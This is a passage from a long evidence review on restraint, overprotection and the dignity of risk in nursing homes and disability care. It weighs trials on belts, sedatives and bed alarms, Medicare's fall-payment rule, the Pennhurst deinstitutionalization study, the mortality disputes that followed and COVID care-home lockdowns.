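That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because restraint in the German trial differed by only 6.5 percentage points between groups, so most residents were unaffected. If the residents who escaped restraint had previously fallen as often as everyone else and then began to fall twice as often, total falls would rise by about 6.5 percent, which the trial could easily have missed. These trials therefore show that a home can cut restraint without a large increase in falls, though some residents may fall after their belts are removed.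 But a belt takes away a person's freedom every day, and decades of research have not shown that it makes them safer.

### Did drugs replace the belts?

A nurse who can't tie a restless man to his chair might ask a doctor to sedate him. The Senate held a workshop on this in July 1991, nine months after the reforms took effect, and published it as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Reducing the Use of Chemical Restraints in Nursing Homes* (1991). The moderator, the pharmacist David Sherman, argued that antipsychotics did little for most of the behaviour they were prescribed for in people with dementia. He also cited research that found two to three times as many hip fractures among nursing home residents who took them as among those who did not, though some of the difference may come from the illness that led to the prescription. But sedation makes people unsteady, so a drug given to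 keep a resident safely in her chair may make her more likely to fall when she gets up.

Sherman also attacked what he called "the illusion of the easier to care for" resident. A sedated person may become incontinent and stop feeding herself, and then she needs more of the staff's time.

The new rules restricted both belts and drugs, so nursing homes did not simply replace belts with drugs in the early 1990s. Ronald Shorr, a geriatrician, and two colleagues found that antipsychotic use in Tennessee nursing homes dropped by about 27 percent as the rules came in. Use climbed again after newer antipsychotics reached the market, and by 2011 almost a quarter of long-stay residents in the country were taking an antipsychotic.

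In 2012 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, started a campaign to reduce antipsychotic prescriptions in nursing homes and tracked the rate in each home. The rate fell by more than a third. But in 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that in each year from 2011 to 2019, about 80 percent of long-stay residents had received a psychotropic drug. Prescriptions of anticonvulsants, some of which are also sedating, had risen as those of antipsychotics fell. Medicare's measure excluded residents with schizophrenia, and some homes had begun reporting that diagnosis for many residents whose medical records did not support it.

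The restraint trials provide less evidence about whether staff replace restraints with drugs. Köpke and colleagues found no significant difference in psychotropic prescriptions, which is reassuring, although a difference of a few percentage points would have been hard to detect. Lai and colleagues found no increase in drug use at a Hong Kong rehabilitation hospital that tried to reduce restraint, but its restraint rate did not fall either, so staff had nothing to replace. In Huizing's trial, the share of residents taking psychoactive drugs rose from about 41 to 57 percent on wards where staff were trained, and from 55 to 57 percent on the other wards. This difference may mean nothing, because some residents had died and others had moved in, but it is a reason to measure drug use in any trial that measures restraint use.

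### Bed alarms

A pressure-pad alarm sounds when a patient starts to get up, and a nurse comes to help. This seems kinder than physical restraint, but a patient who knows that standing up will set off the alarm may well stay where she is. Huizing and colleagues counted infrared sensors as a mild form of restraint.

*Effects of an intervention to increase bed alarm use to prevent falls* (Shorr, Chandler and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known trial, which covered 27,672 patients over 18 months at an urban hospital in Memphis. The researchers randomly assigned eight nursing units to receive training and technical support for alarms, and eight to carry on as before with alarms available. Alarm use rose to 64 days per 1,000 patient-days on the first eight units, compared with fewer than 2 on the others. The increase made no significant difference to falls, injuries or the use of physical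 restraints.

Kenneth Covinsky, a geriatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, described the results on the medical blog GeriPal. The alarm units had 5.76 falls per 1,000 patient-days and the others 4.56. He accepted that the gap was not statistically significant, but thought it "almost certainly rules out any meaningful chance" that this alarm system could reduce falls.

The trial by Shorr and colleagues can't rule out that alarms prevent some falls. It compared how each unit's fall rate had changed from its own starting point, and it was too small to detect a modest effect. Even on the units given support for using alarms, patients had no alarm on 94 percent of days, so a fairly effective alarm might barely have changed the total number of falls. According to *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, the protocol of a later trial, the 2018 Cochrane review pooled two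 trials and estimated that the risk of falling with alarms was 0.93 times the risk without them. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms might prevent more than half of falls or more than double them.

The later trial, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), tested whether wards that already used alarms could safely stop. All 18 wards, in Melbourne, began with their usual alarms. Each month a randomly chosen pair switched, and one ward cut its use to below 3 percent of patients while the other tried to stop altogether. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare each ward with its own past and with wards that have not yet switched.

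No trial can prove that a change causes no extra falls, so hospital managers and clinicians voted beforehand on how many would be tolerable to avoid the expense, staff time and lost sleep that alarms cause. They settled on 2 per 1,000 bed-days. The wards averaged about 10 falls per 1,000 bed-days at the start. With fewer alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 extra falls, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was just under 2. For wards that tried to stop using alarms, the best estimate was 0.90 but the upper limit was 3.68, so Pu and colleagues could not say that stopping was safe.

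The trial supports using fewer alarms only if one accepts the vote on how many extra falls to tolerate. A hospital that would tolerate just one extra fall per 1,000 bed-days would find the result inconclusive. The wards also followed their instructions loosely. Wards told to stop using alarms went a month with none found in the weekly checks only 29 times out of 45. Their patients were also less likely to have a call bell within reach, which might have caused some falls. These patients reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but they did not rate their sleep as better overall.

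There are good reasons to doubt that alarms prevent many falls. Pu and colleagues cite earlier observations that 52 percent of activations were false and that nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. A patient can fall long before then. Some of the nurses interviewed in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* thought the noise could make a confused patient panic and fall. Hospitals still use alarms widely. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a 2026 review, cites findings that alarms were used for 36 percent of patients across 57 US hospitals, and that their use depended more on the unit's custom than on the patient's risk.

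### Medicare stops paying

On 1 October 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat serious injuries from falls in the hospital, which it considered reasonably preventable. KFF Health News' 2019 report *‘Fear Of Falling’* explains that the penalty was modest. Medicare still paid for the patient's stay, but the injury no longer raised the hospital's rate. Congress later added a stiffer penalty, a 1 percent cut in payments to the quarter of hospitals with the most falls and other hospital-acquired conditions.

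Matthew Growdon, Shorr and Sharon Inouye argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017 that such policies had led hospitals to keep old people in bed. ECRI's *Falls vs. Mobility* (2017) quotes their criticism of the "troubling underlying assumption" that keeping patients still reduces falls. They pointed out that immobility in hospital is associated with functional decline and readmission, and thought more movement might prevent injuries in the long run.

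KFF Health News described Dorothy Twigg, a woman in her 80s who lived alone and cooked for herself until she went to an Ohio hospital after a dizzy spell. She spent three days in a bed with side rails and a motion alarm, and could get up only to use a commode beside it. She then needed three months of rehabilitation to walk and look after herself again. According to her cousin, this happened at least five times in two years. The cause of her dizziness may also have weakened her, but few illnesses would account for so much decline in three days.

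Covinsky told KFF Health News that the rule had produced "a climate of fear of falling" among nurses, who expected to be blamed if a patient fell while in their care. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association conceded that the rule might have unintentionally led hospitals to limit movement, but said she was not hearing this from staff, who were getting people up.

Medicare's rule probably does not deserve most of the blame, because older patients were already spending most of their hospital stay in bed before it existed. In data collected in 2006 and 2007, patients aged 65 and over who had been able to walk shortly before admission spent 83 percent of their stay in bed. Asher complained of much the same thing in 1947. The rule may have made this old habit harder to break.

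Shorr led the largest study of what changed after the rule, covering 2,862 nursing units in US hospitals from 2006 to 2015. Falls dropped from 3.9 to 3.0 per 1,000 patient-days, and falls that caused an injury dropped from 1.0 to 0.6. Both were already declining before the rule. Afterward, the yearly decline in falls steepened by about two percentage points, but a steeper decline in injuries became clear only over seven years. The share of patients who were physically restrained fell from 1.6 to 0.6 percent, although this decline slowed after the rule. The rule may have caused the slowdown, or the patients still restrained may have been the hardest to release.

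These results contradict critics' 2009 fear that hospitals would go back to tying people down. They don't show whether the rule kept people in bed, because the researchers didn't measure how much patients moved. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes in those years could explain the trends, and the hospitals had volunteered their data. In a smaller before-and-after study of four hospitals, Elizabeth Fehlberg and colleagues found that staff ordered fewer restraints after the rule but used more bed alarms. Hospitals had to account for restraints to inspectors but could use alarms without limit.

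### How a counted harm displaced an uncounted one

Medicare wanted patients to leave hospital in good condition. Falls are much easier to track than loss of strength, because a fall happens at a known time on a particular ward and someone has to fill in a form. Patients lose strength over days, and the loss often becomes obvious only at home, where it looks like the effect of age or illness. KFF Health News reports that hospitals must record falls but do not usually track how often patients get up.

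Once money and reputation depend on the count, staff have a reason to lower it by whatever means are closest to hand. A ward's fall rate is the product of two things:

falls per patient-day = times a patient gets up each day × chance of a fall each time

Staff can reduce the chance of a fall by walking with the patient, treating her dizziness or strengthening her legs, but all of these take time. They can instead reduce how often she gets up, which takes only an instruction and an alarm.

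Suppose that a woman gets up ten times a day, with a 4 in 10,000 chance of falling each time. Patients like her will have 4 falls per 1,000 days, close to the rate that Shorr's group recorded in 2006. If the ward halves the number of times she gets up, the rate drops to 2 and the ward records an improvement. But suppose that a week in bed also weakens her so much that her chance of falling each time doubles. At home, nobody stops her from getting up ten times a day again, and the rate for women like her rises to 8, twice what it was before she was admitted.

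The ward in this example did have fewer falls and its figures are accurate, so checking them would not show anything wrong. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. When parts of a job compete for a worker's time and an employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. A stronger reward can make the overall result worse. Their analysis suggests either measuring the neglected parts or weakening the reward.

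Growdon, Shorr and Inouye favored measuring more. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good* reports that Inouye wanted Medicare to develop quality measures that promote movement. This is feasible, since Landefeld's Ohio trial measured each patient's independence on arrival and again on leaving. In 2024 Medicare adopted an "age-friendly" measure that asks hospitals whether they have procedures to screen older patients for mobility problems and act on them. A hospital can answer yes even if its patients stay in bed. A step count would be harder to satisfy on paper, but it would tempt staff to make a tired patient walk because the ward is short of its target, and it would not record whether the patient wanted to.

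### Preventing falls without confining people

People who oppose belts and alarms can still support fall prevention, and some of the best evidence in this field is for measures that leave people freer. A 2019 Cochrane review by Catherine Sherrington and colleagues covered 108 randomised trials of exercise for older people living at home. Exercise reduced the rate of falls by 23 percent, and programmes that trained balance and everyday movements worked well. The reviewers rated the evidence as high certainty, which is rare in research on care. The effect on fractures was less certain because few trials were large enough to measure it.

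Preventing falls is harder in care homes. The New Zealand activity programme made no difference to falls, but it relied on care assistants to fit a few repetitions of exercises into the day. Jennifer Hewitt and colleagues tested a more demanding programme, 50 hours of supervised strength and balance training, in a trial of 221 residents across 16 Australian care facilities. Those who trained had less than half as many falls over the year as those who did not. Residents had to be fit enough to take part, so the result doesn't extend to the frailest people, who are also the most likely to be restrained with a belt.

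Taking people off sedating drugs can also reduce falls. In a small New Zealand trial published in 1999, John Campbell and colleagues gradually replaced psychotropic drugs with dummy pills, without telling people when. Falls dropped by 66 percent. Many of those who had stopped their drugs were taking them again a month after the trial ended, so people may not welcome this way of preventing falls.

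In hospitals, where patients have little time to get stronger, the more promising programmes fit precautions to the individual. Patricia Dykes and colleagues tested software that matched precautions to each patient's risks, then printed a bedside poster and a plan for the patient and family. *Fall prevention in acute care hospitals* (2010) reported 3.15 falls per 1,000 patient-days on units that used the software, compared with 4.18 on the others, though injuries did not differ significantly. The Hospital Elder Life Program, which Inouye founded to prevent delirium, gets patients walking with staff or volunteers beside them. KFF Health News cites a study of its sites that recorded no falls during these walks, though a patient could still fall later when she got up alone.

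Anne-Marie Hill and colleagues tested a patient education programme in eight Australian rehabilitation units, introducing it one unit at a time in random order. If a patient could follow the discussion, a trained health professional talked with them about when they were likely to fall and what they could do about it, and passed the patient's concerns on to staff. There were 7.8 falls per 1,000 patient-days with the programme and 13.8 without it, and injuries dropped by a similar proportion. Patients still decided when to get up, and many evidently chose to wait for help.

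## Before-and-after evidence: closing disability institutions and locking down care homes

A belt or a bed alarm affects one part of a person's care, but courts and governments have sometimes changed nearly all of it at once. From the late 1970s, American courts and states moved thousands of people with intellectual disabilities out of large institutions. In March 2020, governments closed care homes to visitors to keep out COVID-19. Researchers could not have arranged either change as an experiment. Because no one chose at random who would go through these changes, researchers have had to compare the same people before and after, or compare them with others who may have differed from the start.

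### Leaving Pennhurst

In *The Origin and Nature of Our Institutional Models*, Wolfensberger (1969) complained that institutions run like hospitals had an "excessive abhorrence of any chance or likelihood of injury". Their designers left out stairs, sharp corners and ordinary hot taps. Without ordinary hot taps, residents were less likely to be scalded but had little chance to learn to run a bath.

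Pennhurst was a state institution in southeastern Pennsylvania. In 1977, federal judge Raymond Broderick ruled that it could not provide constitutionally adequate care, and in March 1978 he ordered that all its residents move into the community. The 1,154 residents had lived there for an average of 24 years. Most had severe or profound disabilities, and about half spoke little or not at all. The US health department paid for a five-year study of what happened to them, reported in *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985).

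The court ensured that people still had support after leaving Pennhurst. Most moved into ordinary houses with two other residents, had staff with them whenever they were at home, and went out to work, school or a day programme every weekday. Each had a case manager with no more than 30 clients. Conroy and Bradley contrast this with the emptying of American psychiatric hospitals, which had discharged many people with a supply of medication and little else. Pennhurst therefore shows what happens when people move to a less restrictive kind of protection, but it provides little evidence about removing protection altogether.

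The researchers asked staff who knew each person well 32 questions about the person's everyday skills, which gave a score from 0 to 128. By 1983 they had scores from before and after the move for 340 people. They matched 191 of these people with someone of the same sex and similar age and ability who was still at Pennhurst. The average score of those who had moved rose from 54.8 to 66.3 over five years, while the average for those who stayed went from 55.0 to 55.7.

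They also followed the same 92 people over time. While still living at Pennhurst, the group averaged 51.4 in 1978 and 51.6 in 1980. After moving, they averaged 59.9 in 1982 and 65.2 in 1983, then stayed level in 1984. Because the scores were flat until people moved, this is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Any other explanation has to involve something that changed at about the same time.

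One such change was in who answered the questions, and staff in the new houses may have been more optimistic than staff at Pennhurst. A woman might also have been able to make tea all along but never been allowed near a kettle. Her score would then rise as soon as she had a kitchen, even if she was no more competent than before. The further rise between 1982 and 1983 is better evidence that people were learning.

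People who started with fewer skills tended to gain more, as did those who could not walk. This counts against the idea that only the most able benefit from leaving an institution. However, both correlations were weak, and people with low scores have more room to improve.

Conroy and Bradley seem too generous in judging that their two methods together came very close to the confidence of a true experiment. They found no good match for 149 of the 340 movers, and the people who had left by 1984 had been somewhat more able in 1978 than the average resident. Some of the gain may also have come from instruction rather than greater freedom, because in 1983 the movers spent about 121 hours a month in day programmes, compared with 33 for their matches at Pennhurst. However, movers who received more hours of training and therapy did not gain more than other movers.

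Problem behaviour, such as aggression, did not improve, but staff often disagreed about how to score it, so the researchers could have missed a modest change.

### What the residents thought

The team interviewed 56 residents in 1980 and again by 1984, when 30 had moved. People with intellectual disabilities often say yes to an interviewer whatever the question, so the team asked the important questions twice in different forms and counted only consistent answers. Of the 30 who moved, 12 consistently said they liked living at Pennhurst when they were there, and 22 consistently said they liked their new homes. Among the 26 who stayed, satisfaction fell from 42 to 35 percent, which could easily be chance.

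Two thirds of the movers consistently said that they were usually happy at Pennhurst, and two thirds said so after they moved. The question may have been too crude to detect a difference, or people may have settled into both places. The interviews still show that most preferred their new homes, which matters to the claim about dignity even if their mood stayed the same. The interviews can't show what the residents who did not speak preferred.

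### Other closures

*Behavioral Outcomes of Deinstitutionalization for People with Intellectual and/or Developmental Disabilities* (Lakin, Larson and Kim, 2011) reviewed 45 American studies of about 5,000 people. In all 11 comparisons between people who left institutions and people who stayed, those who left did better in everyday skills overall, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Another 25 studies followed people over time, and their skills rose in 20 studies and fell in five. Results for problem behaviour were mixed.

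The direction of the results is unusually consistent, but the size of the benefit is unclear because many studies did not report enough data to calculate it. Lakin and colleagues also note that some people went back to institutions and dropped out of the studies, which would make the community homes' results look better than they were. The 45 studies are also not fully independent, since James Conroy, who led much of the Pennhurst research, is an author of more than a dozen of the works that Lakin and colleagues list.

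Lerman, Apgar and Jordan (2005), of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, made a more careful comparison in *Longitudinal changes in adaptive behaviors of movers and stayers*. Three years before the moves began, they assessed 150 people who were due to leave an institution and 150 similar people who were not. Movers became more independent and better at household tasks, while those who stayed lost social and cognitive skills, so part of the advantage of moving was avoiding that decline.

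However, *Longitudinal study on the adaptive and challenging behaviors of deinstitutionalized adults* (Stancliffe, Hayden and colleagues, 2002) followed 148 people in Minnesota and found no gain in everyday skills. Skills declined among people who moved to small facilities run under the same federal programme as the institutions, and did not change among people whose support came from a more flexible fund. According to *A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a British review of the first wave of hospital closures found that most people's quality of life improved, but services differed greatly and some residents saw little change in the support they received. Restrictions such as locked kitchens and fixed bedtimes can continue in small houses.

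### The dispute over deaths

Strauss and Kastner's *Comparative mortality of people with mental retardation in institutions and the community* (1996) compared deaths in California's institutions with deaths in the community from 1980 to 1992. After adjusting for differences in risk, they estimated that the odds of dying were 72 percent higher in the community. They suggested that poorer health care might help explain the difference.

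The result depends heavily on the adjustment, because institutions tended to keep the frailest people. In related research on children, Strauss, Eyman and Grossman noted that an earlier study, which adjusted only for whether people could walk, found similar death rates in the two settings. A fuller adjustment should be better, but only if the records describe people's health accurately.

David Strauss and his colleagues then followed 1,878 people who had moved between April 1993 and March 1996. Center for Health Journalism's *Supreme Court ruling fuels push for community care* reports 51 percent more deaths among them than among comparable people in institutions. Day, Strauss and Shavelle (2005), in *Deinstitutionalization in California*, updated the work to 1999 and counted 81 deaths, 47 percent more than expected. That implies about 55 expected deaths and 26 extra deaths among roughly 2,000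 people.

Several replies appeared in *Mental Retardation* in 1998. Critics questioned whether California's records, which the state kept to plan services, contained enough medical detail for this kind of adjustment. Conroy and a colleague reported that former Pennhurst residents had died at a lower rate in the community than expected. The original Pennhurst report cannot resolve this disagreement because it counts 77 deaths at the institution and 15 in the community by 1984, but far more people had lived at the institution for most of that time. Its figures for where everyone had gone also add up to about 1,062 people instead of 1,154.

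Both sides had interests in the outcome, though this doesn't show that anyone's figures were wrong. Ragged Edge, a disability rights magazine, reported that the federal government paid for most of the 1996 study but that some money came from "allied groups", including a union of psychiatric technicians. Conroy had spent much of his career evaluating community placements, often for government agencies.

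In the California research, people who moved later were more likely to die than people who moved earlier, even after adjustment, and this is hard to interpret. Officials may have moved healthier residents first, based on differences in health that the records, and therefore the adjustment, did not capture. But if so, the early movers would have been healthier than their records showed, which would have hidden extra deaths among them. Alternatively, community services may have become overstretched as more people arrived. Day and colleagues ruled out the short-term stress of the move as the cause and blamed less intensive medical care and supervision.

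In *Deinstitutionalization and Mortality* (2003), Lerman, Apgar and Jordan used the same matched groups as in their research on skills. Age, poor self-care, medical conditions and epilepsy predicted who died, and knowing whether a person had moved did not improve the prediction. The design was better than California's, but the sample was too small to contradict the California result. If 15 of the 150 people who stayed had died, a 47 percent increase would have meant 22 deaths among those who moved, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven.

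The California findings remain serious evidence that leaving an institution in the 1990s led to some people's deaths. Nobody has shown that this happens wherever institutions close, and it probably depends on the medical care people get afterwards. The Pennhurst researchers describe Joan, a woman with Down syndrome who was legally blind. After she moved in 1980, she slapped herself around the eyes more and more often. Her new doctor thought nothing was medically wrong and did not ask to see her. More than two years later, a new manager sent her to an eye hospital, where doctors found that her eyelids had grown inward and were hurting her. After she received artificial eyes, she stopped slapping that part of her face.

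Poor care of this kind is still a danger. Pauline Heslop and colleagues investigated 247 deaths of people with intellectual disabilities in England, and reported in 2014 that 37 percent had died of causes that good health care could have changed, compared with 13 percent in the general population. The study had no comparison group living in institutions. But deaths like these are a poor argument for institutions, because a doctor can visit people at home. They are also not a consequence of allowing the ordinary risks that Perske defended, since nobody gains dignity or skill from an untreated infection.

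### Care homes in lockdown

On 13 March 2020, Medicare's administrators told American nursing homes to turn away nearly all visitors, except when a resident was dying, and to stop group activities and shared meals. Many other countries imposed similar rules, and many homes kept residents in their rooms for weeks. The virus was a real danger to residents. By 18 March, investigators had linked infections in 101 residents, 50 staff and 16 visitors to a nursing home in Kirkland, Washington, one of the first in the country to have an outbreak. About a third of those residents died. In England and Wales, 19,394 care home residents died with COVID-19 between early March and mid-June, 29 percent of all residents' deaths in that period.

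Michael Levere and colleagues studied the wellbeing of nursing home residents in Connecticut, using the assessments that American nursing homes must regularly complete for every resident. Between March and July 2020, the share with depressive symptoms rose by 6 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. The share with substantial unplanned weight loss also rose by 6 points, more than doubling from about 4 percent. Incontinence became more common, and cognition declined. Residents who caught the virus lost the most weight, but those who didn't catch it also lost more than usual.

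Confinement could plausibly cause this. Families often help at mealtimes, and people tend to eat less when alone. Inactivity also wastes muscle, as it did in Kortebein's bed-rest study, and some residents spent weeks in a single room. But other things changed when visits stopped. Staff fell ill or stayed at home, those who came to work wore masks, and residents' friends were dying. Tests were also scarce that spring, so some residents the researchers counted as uninfected had probably had the virus. Because every home in the state locked down at almost the same time, Levere and colleagues had no open homes to compare them with.

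New Brunswick, in Canada, had very few infections in the first wave, so it comes closer to showing the effects of lockdown without an epidemic. Caitlin McArthur and colleagues examined assessments of 765 residents in seven homes there and found no significant change in depression, delirium or problem behaviour by June 2020. This suggests that the virus and the staffing crisis caused some of the harm in Connecticut. The finding does not rule out harm from lockdown, since three months may be too short for decline to appear in routine assessments, and hurried staff may overlook a resident who has become quietly miserable.

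Survey results were bleaker but less reliable. Henriëtte van der Roest and colleagues surveyed 193 Dutch residents, 1,609 relatives and 811 staff six to ten weeks after the Netherlands banned visits. Many residents were lonely, and staff reported that residents' mood and behaviour had worsened. But the researchers had not measured loneliness before the ban, and relatives who were upset about the ban had more reason to respond. Psychologists in Dutch nursing homes told another team that some residents with dementia had become calmer with less noise and fewer people around them.

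### What closing the doors prevented

Nobody knows how many lives the visiting bans saved. They came in alongside masks, testing and restrictions on everyone outside, and the homes that stayed open longest were not a random selection. But visitors were only one route into a home. Suppose that a home has 60 visitors and 80 staff in a week, and that one person in 100 is infectious. The chance that at least one infectious person comes in is

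1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 76 percent.

Banning all visitors reduces the chance to 55 percent. If the home instead admits visitors but tests both them and staff, and catches 70 percent of infectious people, the chance drops to 34 percent. These numbers are invented. Not every infectious person passes on the virus, and a home could not have used this method in March 2020, when there were hardly any tests. The example still shows that a ban on visits achieves less when staff can bring the infection in.

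Staff appear to have been the main route of infection into care homes. Using location data from 50 million American smartphones, M. Keith Chen and colleagues found that about 5 percent of people who spent at least an hour in a nursing home after the visiting ban also went to another one. Homes that shared more staff had more cases. When Alicia Rosello and colleagues modelled outbreaks in English care homes, staff caused most of them and visitors caused few, but most visitors were barred at the time, so they could hardly have caused many. English hospitals also discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes between mid-March and mid-April 2020, many of them untested. The High Court later ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by failing to advise homes to keep new arrivals apart from other residents.

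Joël Belmin and colleagues studied 17 French nursing homes where staff had volunteered to live in with the residents. Only one of the 17 had an infected resident, compared with 48 percent of homes nationally. Homes with such committed staff may also have been careful in other ways, and some may have been in areas with little infection. In the Netherlands, 26 nursing homes let each resident have one regular visitor from May 2020, under strict rules, and Hilde Verbeek and colleagues reported no new infections over the following weeks. Infections were low across the country by then, so this is better evidence about visiting in a quiet period than at the height of an epidemic.

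Christopher Cronin and William Evans counted deaths from all causes in American nursing homes. Homes with the best official quality ratings had fewer COVID-19 deaths than those with the worst, but more deaths from other causes. By late April 2021, the best-rated homes' total deaths were 8.4 percent higher. Cronin and Evans thought stricter isolation might have caused some of these deaths. A less alarming explanation is that a home that keeps the virus out still has its frailest residents, some of whom will die of something else within the year. The finding is a reason to count all deaths when judging a protective measure, but it does not show that isolation killed more people than it saved.

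In the first weeks of the pandemic, with no tests and no vaccine, closing care homes to visitors was a reasonable precaution even without proof that it worked. It became harder to defend once homes could test visitors, and harder still after residents had been vaccinated. A resident with a year to live who goes four months without visits loses a third of the time she has left with her family.

### Risk to the neighbours

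Perske's lathe operators mainly endangered themselves, but a care home resident who hugs an infected grandson may also cause the death of another resident who had no say in the visit. The original dignity of risk principle does not cover this case, because it weighs a person's dignity against that same person's safety. Stopping her to protect the other resident is not paternalism, and Mill allowed society to restrain people to prevent harm to others.

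Lockdown restricted care home residents both for their own good and for their neighbours'. A resident with decision-making capacity might have declined protection from her own visitors for herself, but she could not decline it on her neighbours' behalf. When officials said only that they were protecting "the vulnerable", she could not tell which reason applied. Her informed refusal should count heavily if a rule is for her own good, but less if it is for her neighbours. In that case, the home needs to show that she adds enough danger to justify the restriction and that no milder restriction would be enough. Meeting her daughter in the garden would add much less danger than a visit in a shared lounge, and confining her to her room for others' sake is easier to justify when she has been exposed to the virus.

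Danger to other people was also a concern at Pennhurst, where staff reported that 40 percent of residents threatened or committed physical violence. The judge still ordered all the residents moved to homes where staff were present whenever residents were. Supervision reduced the danger to others without keeping everyone in the institution.

Infection is harder to supervise than violence, but a large home might let groups of residents decide whether to accept visitors. One wing could allow visits and the other could stay closed, so that residents shared the risk mainly with others who had agreed to it. Each wing would need its own staff, because a care assistant who worked in both could carry the virus between them. Someone would also have to choose for residents with advanced dementia, who may not understand why their families have stopped coming.

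## Observation and interviews: why carers overprotect

Much protection consists of small acts, such as buttoning a cardigan for a woman who could do it herself. Nobody orders these acts, whereas somebody has to order a belt or a bed alarm. To explain this everyday overprotection, some researchers have watched carers at work and recorded what they did, and others have asked carers for their reasons.

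### What the observers recorded

The psychologist Margret Baltes led the most detailed observations, in three nursing homes in Pennsylvania and two institutions in Berlin. *Das Abhängigkeitsunterstützungskript im Pflegesetting* (Lukas, 2007), a German dissertation on this research, describes the usual method. Trained observers watched each resident for three minutes at a time during the busiest parts of the day. Every ten seconds they entered a code, alternating between the resident and whoever was with her.

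The observers counted a resident as independent if she washed herself or said she wanted to, and as dependent if she asked for help, accepted it or refused to wash herself. Carers counted as supporting independence if they praised or encouraged a resident's own efforts, and as supporting dependence if they urged her to accept help or scolded her for managing alone. The observers could also record that a carer did not respond or walked away. They left out residents who were bedridden, severely disoriented or acutely ill, so most of the people they watched could do something for themselves.

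Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980), in *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, observed 48 residents and six staff on one ward for an hour each morning over 11 days. Lukas reports that 66 percent of the residents' behavior was independent and 10 percent dependent, and that staff made no response 50 percent of the time, supported dependence 30 percent of the time and supported independence 11 percent of the time. Staff almost always supported a resident's dependent behavior but usually did not react when she did something for herself.

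Staff in another home were more intrusive. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, watched 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. Staff supported dependence almost four times as often as independence. Even when a resident had just done something for herself, staff were about three times as likely to support dependence as independence. A carer might, for example, take the comb from a woman who had begun to do her own hair.

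Barton and colleagues also compared how often each staff response followed a particular resident's act with how often it occurred overall. After a resident acted independently, staff were somewhat less likely than usual to support dependence and, for a short time, slightly more likely to support independence. Staff evidently noticed what residents could do but changed their own behaviour very little in response.

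A larger study in 1983, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, followed 40 residents for 14 days at a time, three times, three months apart. This time Baltes and her colleagues included visitors and other residents. Dependent self-care reliably brought support, while independent self-care brought no reliable response. Reading or chatting brought encouragement some of the time. About half of what residents did was passive, such as staring at a wall, and the people around them generally ignored that too. Yet all the homes in this research officially aimed to preserve residents' independence for as long as possible.

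The results from Berlin were less stark. In one home, about half of what staff did supported independence or activity, and 22 percent supported dependence. But staff made up only about 5 percent of the companions the observers recorded, so this is weak evidence that Berlin's carers were better than Pennsylvania's.

The habit seems to have persisted. Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, made 1,815 structured observations of morning care on eight Dutch wards. Individual staff took over tasks regardless of what the resident could do, though some of the 55 residents, all of whom had dementia, surely needed a lot of help.

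Baltes's coding exaggerates the link between dependence and support. Because accepting help counted as dependent behaviour, a carer who washed a resident's face while the resident sat still could produce a long run of "dependence" followed by "support". Some of the near-perfect link may therefore come from single washes being recorded several times. The lack of response to independent acts is not affected by this problem, but it has an innocent explanation. Adults do not normally praise one another for washing their faces, and Baltes herself acknowledged that ignoring it was ordinary good manners.

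### Dependence as a way of gaining company

Baltes argued that residents could use dependence to get attention. In many homes, busy staff are a resident's main company. If they come promptly when a man cannot cut up his dinner but walk past when he can, he has a reason to leave it uncut.

She called this learned dependency and distinguished it from learned helplessness, because the man with the uncut dinner has learned that his actions make a difference. If Baltes is right, telling staff to stop cutting up his food could leave him more capable but lonelier, unless somebody also sits with him when he eats unaided.

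In her view, dependence could also be sensible. An old woman who doesn't care about paperwork may hand it all to somebody else so that she has the energy to read. The problem in the homes was that staff supported dependence in everything, including tasks that residents might have preferred to do themselves.

A later Berlin study complicates the argument about attention. Baltes and colleagues recorded whether each act was a request or command, a refusal, part of a conversation, or going along with somebody else. More than 80 percent of dependent self-care acts were going along with somebody else, and residents very rarely demanded help. They complied when the people around them gave instructions, and often went back to looking after themselves when those people left. So most of the dependence in this study seems to have begun with the helper. A resident may still comply because it keeps the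 helper in the room, but the codes don't separate that reason from politeness or resignation.

If attention gradually trained people to be dependent, long-stay residents should have been more dependent than newcomers. The 1983 study found similar behaviour whatever the length of stay, and little change over six months. This finding is not decisive, because the most dependent long-stay residents may have died before the study began. Baltes suggested that independence survived because each completed step rewarded the one before, as when a woman washes her face and then puts on her cream. That is plausible, but if residents can stay independent this way, a lack of attention from staff may do less damage than the theory implies.

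Later writers have sometimes claimed more than the observations can support. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, an article on how social life shapes ageing, credits Baltes and her colleague Hans-Werner Wahl with strong evidence that carers treat old people as needy whether or not they are, and adds that such treatment may create the need. The observations are good evidence of how carers behave, but they mostly record what happened over the following seconds or minutes. Avorn and Langer's experiment is better evidence that unneeded help can set people back, but it tested this only with a jigsaw.

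### What staff say

Observers can see a carer take the comb but not why she took it. In *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) asked health workers in Nova Scotia what stops people from applying the dignity of risk, a question Ibrahim and Davis had raised about care homes. They collected more than 600 surveys from hospitals and community services.

Most staff knew little or nothing about the principle of dignity of risk, but most thought it at least moderately important. The main barriers they named were an excessive focus on safety, paternalistic attitudes, fear of liability, and ageism. They also mentioned patients' cognitive problems and a lack of support from managers and teammates. Murray and colleagues published these findings in a conference abstract without percentages, so we can't tell whether nearly all staff cited fear of liability or only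 a large minority did.

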